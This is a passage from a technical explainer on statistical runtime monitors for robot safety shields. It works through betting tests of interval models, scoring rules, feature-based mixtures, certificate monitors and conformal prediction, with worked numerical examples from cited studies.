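Suppose the dry ledge has a slip probability of 0.12 instead of the model's 0.1. The chance of a fall in ten steps is 0.11, well under the shield's limit of 0.20. If a monitor tests 0.12 against 0.1, the log-likelihood ratio grows by an average of 0.0021 per step, and the monitor raises an alarm after about 1,400 steps, or 140 crossings. The alarm is correct because the model is wrong, but the shield is still right to permit the crossing.

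Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove a general version. They test a single transition model against all others and show that the expected delay is finite whenever the true model differs from it in states the system keeps returning to. Detecting any such difference suits their controller, which follows the best plan for one pessimistic model and switches to a learning algorithm when the test rejects that model. But a shield that sends the robot on a detour after each alarm needs a test that ignores small errors.

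### Testing an interval model

The solution is to test the interval model instead. A bet is then fair only if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution within the ranges. The false-alarm bound still holds whichever of these distributions is the true one, even if the environment uses a different one at each step.

On the ledge, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15 and the alternative is still 0.3. The old payoffs of 3 and 0.778 are no longer fair, because their expected value at p = 0.15 is 1.11. The model's closest allowed value to 0.3 is 0.15, which gives payoffs of 0.3/0.15 = 2 for a slip and 0.7/0.85 = 0.824 otherwise. The expected payoff is exactly 1 at p = 0.15 and lower everywhere else in the interval. Growth on the wet ledge falls to 0.072 per step, and the alarm takes about 42 steps. By then the robot has had time to cross four times, and the chance that it has fallen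 at least once is about 94%.

| Slip probabilities the model allows | Payoff for a slip | Payoff for no slip | Growth per step if p is really 0.3 | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.778 | 0.154 | 20 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.824 | 0.072 | 42 |
| 0.05 to 0.166 | 1.81 | 0.839 | 0.055 | 55 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.875 | 0.028 | 106 |

A wider interval tolerates more error but slows detection. This is unavoidable because the bound from Sethi and colleagues depends on the model in the tested set that is hardest to distinguish from the real environment, and widening the set can only make that model harder to distinguish.

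The third row may be the most useful for a shield. Its interval ends at the slip probability where a crossing reaches the shield's limit, so an alarm means that the shield's decision is wrong, not just that the estimate was off. Testing against this interval takes 13 more steps than testing against the one from the builders' data. The interval is easy to find on the ledge, where a single number determines the danger. In a larger model, whether one transition is dangerous depends on the others, so the set of safe models usually can't be described by a separate range for each transition.

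### Two ways to build a fair bet

It isn't obvious how to construct a fair bet against an interval model with more than two outcomes. Kurečka and colleagues compare two methods, both of which turn any set of positive weights into a fair bet.

The scale construction treats the weights w(x) as relative payoffs and divides them all by the same number, the largest expected value they can have under the model:

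e(x) = w(x) / (maximum over allowed p of the sum of p(x) × w(x)).

To find the maximum in an interval model, the monitor assigns each outcome its lowest allowed probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of decreasing weight, raising each outcome to its upper limit before moving to the next.

The reverse information projection starts from an alternative distribution q and finds the allowed distribution p* that is closest to it, meaning that KL(q‖p*) is as small as possible. The payoff is the likelihood ratio e(x) = q(x)/p*(x). In an interval model, with lower limits a(x) and upper limits b(x), the projection is

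p*(x) = q(x)/μ, raised to a(x) if it is lower and cut to b(x) if it is higher,

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both calculations mainly require sorting the possible next states, so the time per step depends on how many there are and not on the size of the whole model.

Suppose a drone tries to fly one cell north. The model's ranges are 0.70 to 0.90 for arriving one cell north, 0.05 to 0.20 for northeast and 0.02 to 0.10 for not moving, with best estimates of 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. A failing motor has changed the real probabilities to 0.60, 0.12 and 0.28. Projecting this distribution onto the ranges lowers the third probability to its limit of 0.10 and divides the remaining 0.90 in the ratio of 0.60 to 0.12, so p* = (0.75, 0.15, 0.10). Dividing each real probability by its projected value gives likelihood ratios of 0.8, 0.8 and 2.8. The first two are equal because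 the ranges can explain how often the drone arrives north relative to northeast. Only the ratio for not moving is above 1, so only that outcome counts as evidence against the model.

A natural choice of weights for the scale construction is the likelihood ratio against the best estimates, which is 0.75, 0.857 and 4.67. The largest expected value the ranges allow is 1.163, at (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and dividing the weights by it gives payoffs of 0.645, 0.737 and 4.01. Both bets are fair, but the projection grows by 0.128 per step and the scaled bet by 0.089, so at α = 0.05 they raise an alarm after about 23 and 34 steps, respectively.

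The scaled bet is weaker because it is too large for this environment. It gains more when the drone doesn't move but loses more on every ordinary move. Scaling can produce the same payoffs as the projection, but only if the weights already have the right proportions. The two methods differ more when the alternative lies inside the ranges. The projection of such a distribution is the distribution itself, so every payoff is 1 and the wealth doesn't change. If the model is right, no fair bet can do better, since any other bet loses log-wealth on average. The scale construction gives constant payoffs only if the weights are constant.

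Kurečka and colleagues tested both constructions on 210,221 simulated runs in which the model was wrong and a reference monitor that used the true probabilities raised an alarm. For monitors whose bets depend only on how well each outcome fits the prediction, the projection was faster in 77.2% of runs and slower in 5.0%, although the scaled version detected the mismatch in more runs overall. The two hardly differed for monitors with a more flexible choice of weights, so the projection is most useful when the weights are crude.

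### Why other monitors can't do better

Not all valid monitors place bets. One could count slips over a fixed window, for example. For some sets of models, a monitor that doesn't bet can outperform every monitor that does. Kurečka and colleagues cite problems in which no betting monitor can gain evidence and statisticians have to use a more general method.

They prove that, for polytopic models, for every monitor with false-alarm level α there is a betting monitor with the same level that raises its first alarm no later on every history the model allows. A model is polytopic if the allowed next-state distributions after each history are all the weighted averages of a finite list of distributions. Interval models are polytopic.

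When the model is a single distribution, the matching bets are easy to construct from any valid monitor, and Ramdas and colleagues use this idea in their proofs. The wealth after each step is the probability under the model, given the steps so far, that the monitor will raise an alarm during the run, divided by the same probability at the start. For example, suppose the monitor raises an alarm if the robot slips at least four times in ten steps. On the dry ledge, the probability of an alarm is 0.0128 at the start. If the first step is a slip, the probability rises to 0.053, so the payoff is 4.1. Otherwise, it drops to 0.0083, and the payoff is 0.65. The expected payoff is 1, and the wealth is 1/0.0128 when the monitor raises an alarm.

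An interval model is harder to test because this probability differs between the distributions it allows, so a bet that is fair for one may be unfair for another. The proof relies on the ranges applying separately after each history, so that the environment can switch from one allowed process to another at any step and the result is still allowed. If the builders know that the slip probability is the same at every step, but not what it is, the set of possible models doesn't have this property and the theorem doesn't cover it. Wang and Si describe practical cases of this kind, such as a medical model in which genetic background affects many of a patient's transitions at once. Monitoring the ranges separately is still valid in such cases, but it may miss a mismatch that only shows up when the transitions are considered together.

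The theorem also doesn't specify which bets to place. Never betting is a valid strategy too, but it never raises an alarm. The same paper shows that, for a polytopic model and any given fair bet, some projection bet pays at least as much on every outcome, so the search can be limited to projection bets. The remaining problem is to choose the alternative q.

### Averaging over unknown alternatives

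The calculations for the ledge assumed that the monitor bets on the true slip probability, 0.3. If the true probability is actually 0.2, the chance of a fall is 0.27, so the shield should block the crossing. But a monitor that bets on 0.3 against the interval from 0.05 to 0.15 loses 0.017 of log-wealth per step on average, so it will probably never raise an alarm. Its log-wealth grows on average only if the slip probability is above 0.219. A monitor that bets on 0.2 would raise an alarm after about 330 steps.

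Since the true value is unknown, the monitor can divide its initial wealth among several gamblers, each with a different alternative. The total wealth still comes from fair bets, so an alarm at 1/α remains valid. For example, three gamblers might each start with a third of the wealth and bet on 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the true value is 0.3, the gambler with that alternative has to multiply its share by 60 instead of 20. This adds at most ln 3/0.072 ≈ 15 steps, so the alarm comes after at most about 57 steps instead of 42. Kurečka and colleagues show that such a group is equivalent to a single gambler who gives more weight to the alternatives that have done best so far.

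The group can also contain every possible alternative. For a distribution over several outcomes, the usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which spreads the initial wealth over all probability vectors and has one positive parameter γ(x) for each outcome. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the average likelihood ratio under such a prior is a fair wealth process against a single model. The resulting monitor is simple to run. At each step, it bets on the estimate

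q(x) = (number of times x has occurred + γ(x)) / (total number of observations + sum of all γ).

On the ledge, with both parameters set to 1, the first estimate of the slip probability is 0.5, and after k slips in n steps it is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The monitor doesn't even have to track the individual bets, because *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives a closed formula for the average ratio. For the ledge and the model p = 0.1, it reduces to

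wealth = [k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!] / [0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

After six slips in 20 steps, the average wealth is 5.4, whereas the monitor that bet on 0.3 from the start has 21.6 and has already raised its alarm. After nine slips in 30 steps, the average reaches 20.6. Not knowing the alternative therefore delays the alarm by about ten steps.

The formula works only against a single model. To test an interval, the monitor must first project each alternative onto it. Alternatives between 0.05 and 0.15 then have payoffs of 1, those above 0.15 are tested against 0.15, and those below 0.05 are tested against 0.05. With all alternatives weighted equally and slips on 30% of steps, the wealth reaches 20 after about 70 steps, compared with 42 for the monitor that bet on 0.3.

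The prior affects how quickly the test detects an error but not the false-alarm level, because every average of fair bets is fair. The builders can therefore give more weight to the errors they consider likely, such as those caused by a wet floor. For one family of bets with adjustable parameters, Kurečka and colleagues prove that the average's log-wealth falls behind that of the best fixed choice by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the best choice gains g in log-wealth per step, falling behind by R delays the alarm by about R/g steps.

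Wang and Si use a product Dirichlet prior for a complete Markov chain, with an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state. The wealth is then the product of one formula per state, so the test loses some wealth learning each state's distribution separately. This loss is acceptable on the ledge, where the slip probability is the same everywhere and a single estimate is enough. For a drone with 500 state-action pairs, the test would have to learn 500 separate distributions, even if the same wind had shifted all of them.

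## Choosing which evidence the monitor pools

The drone that needs 500 separate estimates to detect one wind shows that fair bets alone don't make a monitor fast. Speed also depends on which observations the monitor treats as evidence about the same error. Keeping a separate estimate for every state and action lets the monitor detect any mismatch in principle, but it learns slowly. Pooling all observations into a single estimate makes it learn quickly, but errors in different places can then cancel out.

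Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with a line of 13 cells, where an agent tries to move one cell left or right. The model gives each move a 0.75 chance of success, with a range of 0.65 to 0.85, and a failed move takes the agent one cell the other way. In the real environment, wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the range. The agent tries to move left 90% of the time, and the false-alarm level is α = 0.05.

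A monitor given the real probabilities gains 0.021 in log-wealth per move to the left and 0.051 per move to the right. With 90% of moves to the left, the average gain is 0.024, so its wealth should reach 20 after about ln(20)/0.024 ≈ 125 steps. In the simulations it took about 130. The other monitors aren't given the wind probabilities and have to learn good bets as they run.

| What the monitor bets on | Steps to the alarm with the best fixed bet | Steps when it has to learn the bet |
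|---|---|---|
| the real probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |
| the coordinates of the cells | 175 | 350 |
| how well each outcome fits the prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| a separate estimate for each cell and action | – | 2,100 |

### A separate estimate for each transition

The slowest monitor in the table uses a method from *Sequential One-Sided Hypothesis Testing of Markov Chains* (Fields, Javidi and Shekhar, 2025). It uses the likelihood ratio from the previous section, but estimates the alternative from the transitions seen so far. Fields and colleagues test a single known model and show that, as α gets smaller, the delay approaches that of a test that is given the alternative, provided the estimator learns fast enough. Kurečka and colleagues extended the method to interval models by projecting each estimate onto the ranges.

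On the windy line, the agent's leftward choices and the wind happen to balance, so the agent visits all 13 cells equally often, about 160 times each in 2,100 steps. The transition-wise monitor therefore gets more data from each cell than the fully informed monitor needs from the whole line. But it has to estimate the wind separately in each cell, and many of its bets lose wealth while those estimates are poor.

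Sethi and colleagues take a more cautious approach to the same data. For each state, they multiply the number of visits by the divergence between the observed frequencies and the model's probabilities, and add up the results for the allowed model that fits best. Because the observed frequencies always fit the data better than the truth does, the alarm threshold has to be higher than ln(1/α). For m states with N(x) visits to state x, it is

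ln(1/α) + (m − 1) × sum over x of [1 + ln(1 + N(x)/(m − 1))].

The second term doesn't depend on α, so it becomes unimportant when α is extremely small, and the test is optimal in that limit. At α = 0.05, the second term dominates. For 13 states it is 156 before the first step, whereas ln 20 is only about 3. By this formula, the test would need roughly 50,000 steps to detect the wind. Consistent with this, Kurečka and colleagues found that the test never raised an alarm in the grid environments described below.

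### Scoring the predictions

A scoring rule converts a prediction and an outcome into a number that is lower when the prediction was better. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use two such rules, one of which is the Brier score:

score = sum over x of (predicted probability of x − 1 if x occurred, or − 0 if it didn't)².

On the ledge, the model predicts a slip with probability 0.1. A slip scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 and a step without a slip scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The average score is 0.18 if the model is right and 0.50 on the wet ledge. The monitor pools evidence from all states by including their scores in the same average.

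An average score of 0.50 does not by itself show that the model is wrong, because a correct model of a fair coin has the same average. Henzinger and colleagues estimate the average score with an interval that is valid at all steps at once, and their second monitor compares the model's score with that of a reference model. They tested the second monitor on eight Markov chains, with five runs of up to 1,000 steps for each comparison. When the model's probabilities were inverted, so that rare events became common, the monitor identified the true chain as the better model after 29 to 52 steps on average. When the error was random noise of up to 0.05 in each entry, it needed 71 to 105 steps on five chains and reached no decision on the other three.

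Kurečka and colleagues turned the scores into bets to compare them with the other monitors. These bets depend only on the probability the model assigned to the outcome, not on which outcome occurred. On the windy line, the model always assigns 0.75 to one neighbour and 0.25 to the other, so the monitor records only whether the likely or the unlikely outcome occurred. The unlikely outcome occurs on 45% of moves to the left and 5% of moves to the right. With 90% of moves to the left, its overall frequency is 41%, which is above the upper limit of 35%, so the monitor slowly gains wealth.

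If the agent chooses left and right equally often, the errors for the two actions cancel. The unlikely outcome occurs in (45% + 5%)/2 = 25% of steps, exactly as predicted, and the average Brier score is also exactly what the model implies. No bet of this form can gain wealth on average, however long the monitor runs, and the same is true whenever the agent randomly picks left between 25% and 75% of the time. A monitor given the real probabilities would detect the wind after about 83 steps.

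### Sharing evidence through features

A monitor can avoid both problems if the designer tells it which transitions resemble each other. Kurečka and colleagues do this with features, which are numbers that describe a possible transition, such as the model's probability for it or the coordinate of the cell it leads to. Each outcome x gets a weight

w(x) = exp(θ₁ × first feature of x + θ₂ × second feature of x + …),

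and one of the constructions from the previous section converts the weights into a fair bet. The parameters θ are the same in every state.

For the line, the features are the logarithm of the predicted probability and the coordinate. For example, the weights θ = (1, 0.5) multiply the odds of ending up on the right by e ≈ 2.7, because the two neighbours are two cells apart. For a move to the left, the probability of ending up on the right rises from 0.25 to 0.48, compared with a real value of 0.45. For a move to the right, it rises from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.95. One parameter thus describes the wind fairly well in all 13 cells and for both actions.

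The right parameters are unknown in advance, so the monitor splits its initial wealth equally among 300 random parameter vectors. Kurečka and colleagues call this a mixture of linear monitors. Their bound on how far the mixture can fall behind the best fixed parameters is proportional to the number of features. If the features and the spread of the random parameters are both about 1, each feature adds at most about 8 units of log-wealth to this gap after 1,000 steps. The actual penalty is usually much smaller. On the line, learning two parameters delayed the alarm from 175 to 350 steps, a penalty of about 3 units of log-wealth. Each added feature still increases the penalty, so a designer can't include everything that might matter.

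A monitor can also miss model errors that its features don't capture. Suppose the wind blew right in one half of the line and left in the other. The coordinate monitor applies the same shift everywhere, so if the agent divided its time equally between the halves, losses in one would offset gains in the other. Adding a feature for the half of the line would fix this, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

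### The larger comparison

Kurečka and colleagues also ran the monitors on 23 environments, 18 of them Markov chains from a standard collection for testing model checkers and five of them grids. They combined these with various errors and widths of the interval model to get 925 cases, each with 300 traces of 10,000 steps. The table compares the monitors on the 210,221 traces from the previous section in which the reference monitor raised an alarm, about 90% of the traces in which the model was wrong. The mixture here uses only features of the predicted probability and no coordinates.

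| Monitor | Traces with no alarm | Mixture was faster | Mixture was slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixture of linear monitors | 5.0% | – | – |
| scoring rule | 15.8% | 35.3% | 11.6% |
| transition-wise | 21.5% | 20.4% | 12.0% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The transition-wise monitor did well on small models, where the agent revisits the same states many times.

The choice of errors probably favours the mixture. One of the nine perturbations raises each probability to the fourth power, and another replaces it with its inverse. A single feature, the logarithm of the predicted probability, is enough to undo either one, apart from a small correction for very low values. Real mismatches need not be simple functions of the model's own probabilities. The mismatch caused by the wind is not, and this version of the mixture did much worse on the grids.

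The grid environments test the coordinate features. They range from an 8 × 8 grid with moving obstacles to a line of 1,250 cells, and a wind blows in one direction while the agent moves at random. The mixture with coordinate features detected almost twice as many mismatches as the mixture without them, 3.0 times as many as the scoring rule and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise monitor. It missed at most four traces that any of the others caught. Where both it and the transition-wise monitor raised an alarm, it was at least ten times faster in over 70% of cases. On the longest line, a trace has only about four moves per cell, which is too few to estimate each cell separately. The designers knew that the error was a constant wind, so these results show what the mixture can achieve with the right features.

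In the slowest environment, where a state has up to 125 possible successors, a step took between 0.02 milliseconds for the transition-wise monitor and 6.5 milliseconds for the mixture on one processor core. The monitors ran faster on a model with 18 million states because its states have fewer successors. The mixture is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times per second, but too slow for a motor controller that acts every millisecond. The monitor from Henzinger and colleagues took about 0.26 milliseconds even with a million possible outcomes.

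### The policy determines what the monitor can detect

All these monitors learn only from transitions that occur. On the windy line, a monitor given the real probabilities needs about 59 steps to detect the mismatch if the agent always goes right, but 141 if it always goes left, because moves to the right give stronger evidence of the same mismatch. Sethi and colleagues note that some bounds from reinforcement learning apply to algorithms that can choose which states to visit, and so can stay in the most informative one. A monitor can't do this because the agent decides where to go.

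A shield narrows the evidence further by blocking actions. If its model exaggerates the danger of an action, the shield blocks the action and the monitor never gets data that would show the error. If the model understates the danger, the shield permits the action, but the monitor gets data only when the agent takes it. A trained agent may settle into a few routes and leave most permitted actions untested. The problem is worst for emergency manoeuvres, such as full braking, because they are rare and the guarantee depends on them.

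The false-alarm bound holds whatever the agent does, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the model is right about actions the agent hasn't taken. Operators should therefore check both the wealth and how often the agent has tried each safety-critical action. They can also have the agent gather evidence where mistakes would do little harm, for example by having a car brake hard on an empty road.

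### Slips on safe ground

On the wet ledge, the robot has very probably fallen by the time the interval monitor raises an alarm. But suppose the robot first walks 60 steps across a floor of the same material, where slipping does no harm and the builders' interval of 0.05 to 0.15 also applies. If the floor is as wet as the ledge, the monitor will more often than not raise an alarm before the robot reaches the ledge.

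This assumes that the floor and the ledge have similar slip probabilities. If only the ledge is wet, the robot slips on average 6 times on the floor and 3 times on the ledge, which is 9 slips in 70 steps, or 13%. That is within the interval, so a monitor that pools all the steps will probably never raise an alarm, even though half of the crossings fail. Pooling the two actions hid the wind in the same way.

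If only the floor is wet, the monitor raises an alarm even though the crossing is safe. The alarm is still correct, because the model is wrong about the floor. Pooling can't cause false alarms, because each bet is fair under the ranges the model allows for that step. A mistaken assumption about which steps are similar can only delay or prevent an alarm.

The monitor can also hedge by putting half its initial wealth on bets that pool all steps and half on bets that use only the ledge. If only the ledge is wet, splitting the wealth adds about 10 steps to the delay there. That small extra delay is worth accepting to remove the blind spot, though the robot would still need about five crossings before the alarm.

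### Mismatch that does not affect safety

A monitor that detects every model error will also raise alarms about errors that don't matter. To avoid this, Henzinger and colleagues give more weight to certain states and transitions. In one of their examples, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave. The real system has two transitions that the model lacks. One stays within the group and is harmless, while the other leads out of it and reduces the probability of remaining safe from 0.9 to zero. They give transitions out of the group full weight and all others a weight of 0.05. In an example run, the weighted monitor detected the difference between the model and the environment sooner than the unweighted one. In a second example, where the model was wrong only in states that didn't affect the property, the weighted monitor correctly found no difference. However,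 its interval narrows more slowly, and someone has to choose the weights.

Another option is to test only the inequality that the safety proof needs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for proofs that use a certificate, a function that assigns a number to each state and must not increase on average by more than a stated amount at each step. For a safety property, the number can be an upper bound on the probability of an accident. If it never rises on average, the overall probability of an accident is at most the number's starting value. The model's transition probabilities can be wrong without invalidating the proof, as long as this inequality still holds.

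A shield already computes numbers of this kind, since the risk of an action is the average danger of the next state according to the model. The monitor can compare the danger of each state the agent reaches with the risk the shield calculated beforehand. At the start of the ledge the risk is 0.080. After a step without a slip the danger drops to 0.072, and after a slip it rises to 0.157. If p = 0.1, these average 0.080, but on the wet ledge they average 0.097. If slips are rarer than the model assumes, the average is below 0.080, and the monitor has no evidence against the shield. The monitor also ignores a slip on the final step unless the previous step was a slip too, because a single slip there can't lead to a fall.

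Giacobbe and colleagues convert each change in the certificate's value into a score by subtracting the allowed change and dividing by a bound on how far the result can fall below zero. The monitor chooses a stake between 0 and 1 and multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. Their example is a robot that moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 and slips back by the same distance a quarter of the time. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must shrink by 0.005 per step on average. If the monitor knows the exact step size, a slip scores 0.75 and a forward step scores −0.25. If it doesn't, it must allow for the robot jumping straight to the target, so at a distance of 5 a slip scores only 0.002. A slip can then increase the wealth by at most 0.2%, compared with 75% when the step size is known.

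An alarm from such a monitor means that the proof no longer applies, but the property may still hold. Suppose a hill raises the robot's slip probability by up to 0.2. Even at the steepest point, its distance to the target shrinks by 0.001 per step on average, so the robot will reach the target. The alarm is still justified, because the certificate required the distance to shrink by 0.005 per step.

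Certificate monitors have to pool evidence too. In a simulated building with 8% heating loss, the certificate's condition failed in about a quarter of the observations but held on average over the whole run. A monitor that weighted all past scores equally raised no alarm in 50 runs, while one that gave more weight to scores from nearby states raised an alarm in all 50, after a median of 3,043 steps. Across 18 settings with simulated control systems, Giacobbe and colleagues report detection rates of 83.8% for the monitor that favoured nearby states and 29.7% for the one that didn't. Favouring nearby states slows detection when the violation is the same everywhere, because it discards useful evidence. In a synthetic test with a persistent violation, it raised the median delay from 2,126 to 3,351 steps.

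Some violations are too weak for any of these monitors to detect reliably. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's output by 20%, every monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs. When they weakened it by 5%, the condition failed at every step, but no monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 runs. Their theoretical guarantee explains why, since the number of steps it requires grows with the inverse square of the average score. A violation half as strong therefore needs four times as much data. Weak violations can still matter because the danger accumulates. If the expected danger rises by 0.001 per step, it can grow by 0.1 over 100 steps, which is more than the fall probability the shield calculated for the dry ledge.

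## Bounding prediction error with conformal prediction

The monitors so far compare each transition with the probabilities in a model. Many neural networks that predict motion output only a single next state, such as the drone's position a tenth of a second from now, with no probabilities from which to compute a likelihood ratio. Conformal prediction instead uses the network's past errors to build a region around each new prediction. Under one assumption about the data, the region contains the true next state with a chosen probability. The method works for any predictor, although a poor one gets a large region.

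### From past errors to a radius

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses n transitions that the builders kept out of the training data. For each one, they compute a score, usually the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the radius, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

In this section, the target miss rate α is the accepted probability that the next state falls outside the region. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the radius is the 95th smallest error.

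If every ordering of the 99 old scores and the next one is equally likely, the next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form, in which the next score is at most the k-th smallest of n old scores with probability at least k/(n + 1). With fewer than 19 scores and α = 0.05, k is larger than n and the radius has to be infinite, because there are too few errors to bound the next one with 95% confidence.

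A shield permits an action only if every state in the prediction region is safe. If the region's radius is 0.2 metres and a robot must stay 0.5 metres from a wall, the predicted distance must be at least 0.7 metres. For a moving obstacle, the network must also predict the obstacle's position, and if both predictions can be off by 0.2 metres, the required distance is 0.9 metres.

### What the guarantee covers

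Statisticians call the guarantee marginal coverage because the 95% is an average over the calibration data, the state the robot is in and the outcome of the step. The guarantee doesn't have to hold in any particular state. Suppose a tenth of the transitions come from wet floor. A region that always contains the next state on dry floor, but only half the time on wet floor, still has 95% coverage overall. Coverage can likewise be low during rare emergency manoeuvres while the average stays at 95%.

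The radius also depends on which calibration data happen to be drawn. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, about one calibration set in 40 gives a radius whose true coverage is below 90%. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) guards against this by replacing α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of scores and δ is the accepted probability that true coverage still falls below 1 − α. If α and δ are both 0.05, the replacement is positive only with at least 600 scores. With 2,400 scores it is 0.025.

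The 95% guarantee also covers only a single step. If misses are independent, a ten-step crossing has a 40% chance of at least one miss. To cover a whole run, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the largest error in the run as its score. The region is then a tube around the predicted path that contains the entire true path with probability 95%. Each run yields only one score, so the builders need 99 runs to get 99 scores.

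### Why a closed-loop run breaks the assumption

The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the scores doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive transitions from one run usually aren't. When a robot enters a slippery area, for example, the model's prediction errors are large for several steps in a row, and shuffling the steps would break up that run of large errors.

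Treating each whole run as one data point solves this problem if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Feldman and colleagues built an alert for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres on aircraft whose parameters are only partly known. They simulated aircraft with random parameters until 50 runs had exceeded a limit on lateral acceleration, then used these runs to calibrate an alert that should come at least 0.25 seconds before a violation. In tests with ten such calibrations and 500 runs, the rate of missed warnings stayed below the maximum they had chosen. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft is one more draw from the simulated range. If its parameters lie outside that range, the guarantee no longer applies, and the alert wouldn't reveal this because it predicts violations of the acceleration limit and doesn't check the model for errors.

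Calibrating on whole runs doesn't help if the agent's behaviour changes between calibration and use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example that data on how people cross in front of a slow car doesn't describe how they cross in front of one that accelerates. With a shield, the problem is circular because the radius affects which actions the shield permits, those actions affect how pedestrians move, and the pedestrians' movements determine what the radius should be.

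Choosing actions by their predicted safety adds a further bias toward underestimating risk. Suppose ten actions are equally safe, their prediction errors are independent, and each has a 5% chance of an optimistic error larger than the radius. The action that looks safest has the most optimistic error, so that error has a 40% chance of exceeding the radius. Errors for similar actions are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller but never reverses it.

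### Widening the radius for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction keeps the coverage guarantee under a distribution shift of limited size. The builders choose r, the largest difference they expect between the score distributions in calibration and in use, and enlarge the radius enough to cover every shift up to r. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe several ways to measure the difference. One combines a change of up to ε in every score with an arbitrary change in a fraction ρ of the scores. With 99 scores, α = 0.05, ε = 0.05 metres and ρ = 0.02, the builders can set the radius to the 97th smallest score plus 0.05 metres. If ρ is above 0.04, the radius is infinite.

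The bound r serves the same purpose as the ranges in an interval model. The guarantee holds if the real shift is within r, and a larger shift is a mismatch. But r is harder to choose than a range for a slip probability, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know it without prior information. They reduce the problem by assuming that the robot can observe a quantity that explains the shift, such as traffic density. A generative neural network then produces synthetic errors for the observed conditions, and r only has to cover the difference between these and the real errors. They estimate that difference from a small amount of real data.

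The test used a simulator in which a car had to avoid two other moving agents, with ten environments that differed more and more from the original one. The target coverage was 90%. Regions calibrated once on the original environment led to frequent collisions when the car followed a fixed plan, and regions based on synthetic data without the correction led to some collisions. With the correction, coverage was at least about 90% and there were almost no collisions in any environment. Replanning at every step also prevented many collisions when coverage was poor, so a low collision rate doesn't show that the regions are valid. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors and planning took up to half a second per step, but the simulated car's time step was an eighth of a second.

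Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive the correction for a changed policy from a limit on how strongly the environment reacts. If changing the car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared can move the pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, a policy that changes it by 0.5 needs an extra 0.15 metres of radius. The planner starts with a radius large enough for any policy, collects data, recalibrates and adds the correction before each update. The limit on the pedestrian's reaction is an assumption about the environment and could be wrong.

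### Adapting the radius online

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, does not need a bound on the shift. After each step it checks whether the true state was inside the region and adjusts the miss rate it uses to choose the next radius:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, α is the fixed target and λ is the step size. If α(t) = α = 0.05 and λ = 0.02, a miss lowers the next α(t) to 0.05 + 0.02 × (0.05 − 1) = 0.031, and a hit raises it to 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.051. A miss therefore enlarges the next region, and it takes 19 hits to return α(t) to 0.05. The table shows how several misses in a row change the radius, with the same 99 scores throughout.

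| Misses in a row | α(t) | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 95th smallest score |
| 1 | 0.031 | 97th smallest score |
| 2 | 0.012 | 99th smallest score, the largest |
| 3 | −0.007 | infinite |

After the third miss, the region contains every state, so no action passes the shield's check. The radius becomes finite again after 17 hits, when α(t) reaches 0.01.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, α(t) changes by λ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It can never move far from the range between 0 and 1, because a region that contains everything can't miss and an empty region always does. The average miss rate must therefore approach α. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state the bound, which for these numbers is

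|average miss rate − 0.05| ≤ (0.95 + 0.02)/(0.02 × T) = 48.5/T.

The average miss rate is at most 9.9% after 1,000 steps and within half a percentage point of the target after 10,000 steps. These bounds require no assumptions about the environment, not even that the errors are random.

This also means that the guarantee covers only the long-run average, not the next step. A method that ignored the data could satisfy it by predicting "anything" on 19 steps out of 20 and "nothing" on the twentieth. Adaptive inference behaves more sensibly, but it can still be wrong when the robot moves from an easy stretch to a harder area. Errors are small in the easy stretch, so α(t) rises and the radius shrinks, which leaves the shield with its smallest margin when the harder area begins. After 200 hits in a row, α(t) is 0.25 and the radius is only the 75th smallest score.

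### Inferring the dynamics before bounding the error

Kwon and colleagues, whose shield infers hidden quantities such as friction, predict the next state with a function encoder, a set of neural networks that each represent one basic pattern of motion. The prediction is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. The shield recalculates the weights from recent transitions by least squares, which is quick because the networks need no retraining. The agent also receives the weights as input, so it can adapt its behaviour.

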